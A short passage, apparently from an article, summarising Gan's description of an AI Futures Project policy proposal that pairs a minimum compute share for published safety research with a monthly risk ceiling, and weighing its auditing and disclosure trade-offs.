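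Gan describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project that combines a minimum share of compute for "transparent safety research" with a monthly ceiling on risk. Transparency addresses the main weakness of a minimum share, which is that auditors can count chip-hours but can't judge the quality of the research from them. If companies had to publish the work that counted towards the minimum, outside scientists could judge its quality and rivals could use the results. Companies would have to withhold some findings, such as new ways to defeat a safeguard, and they would probably try to extend that exception to anything of commercial value.
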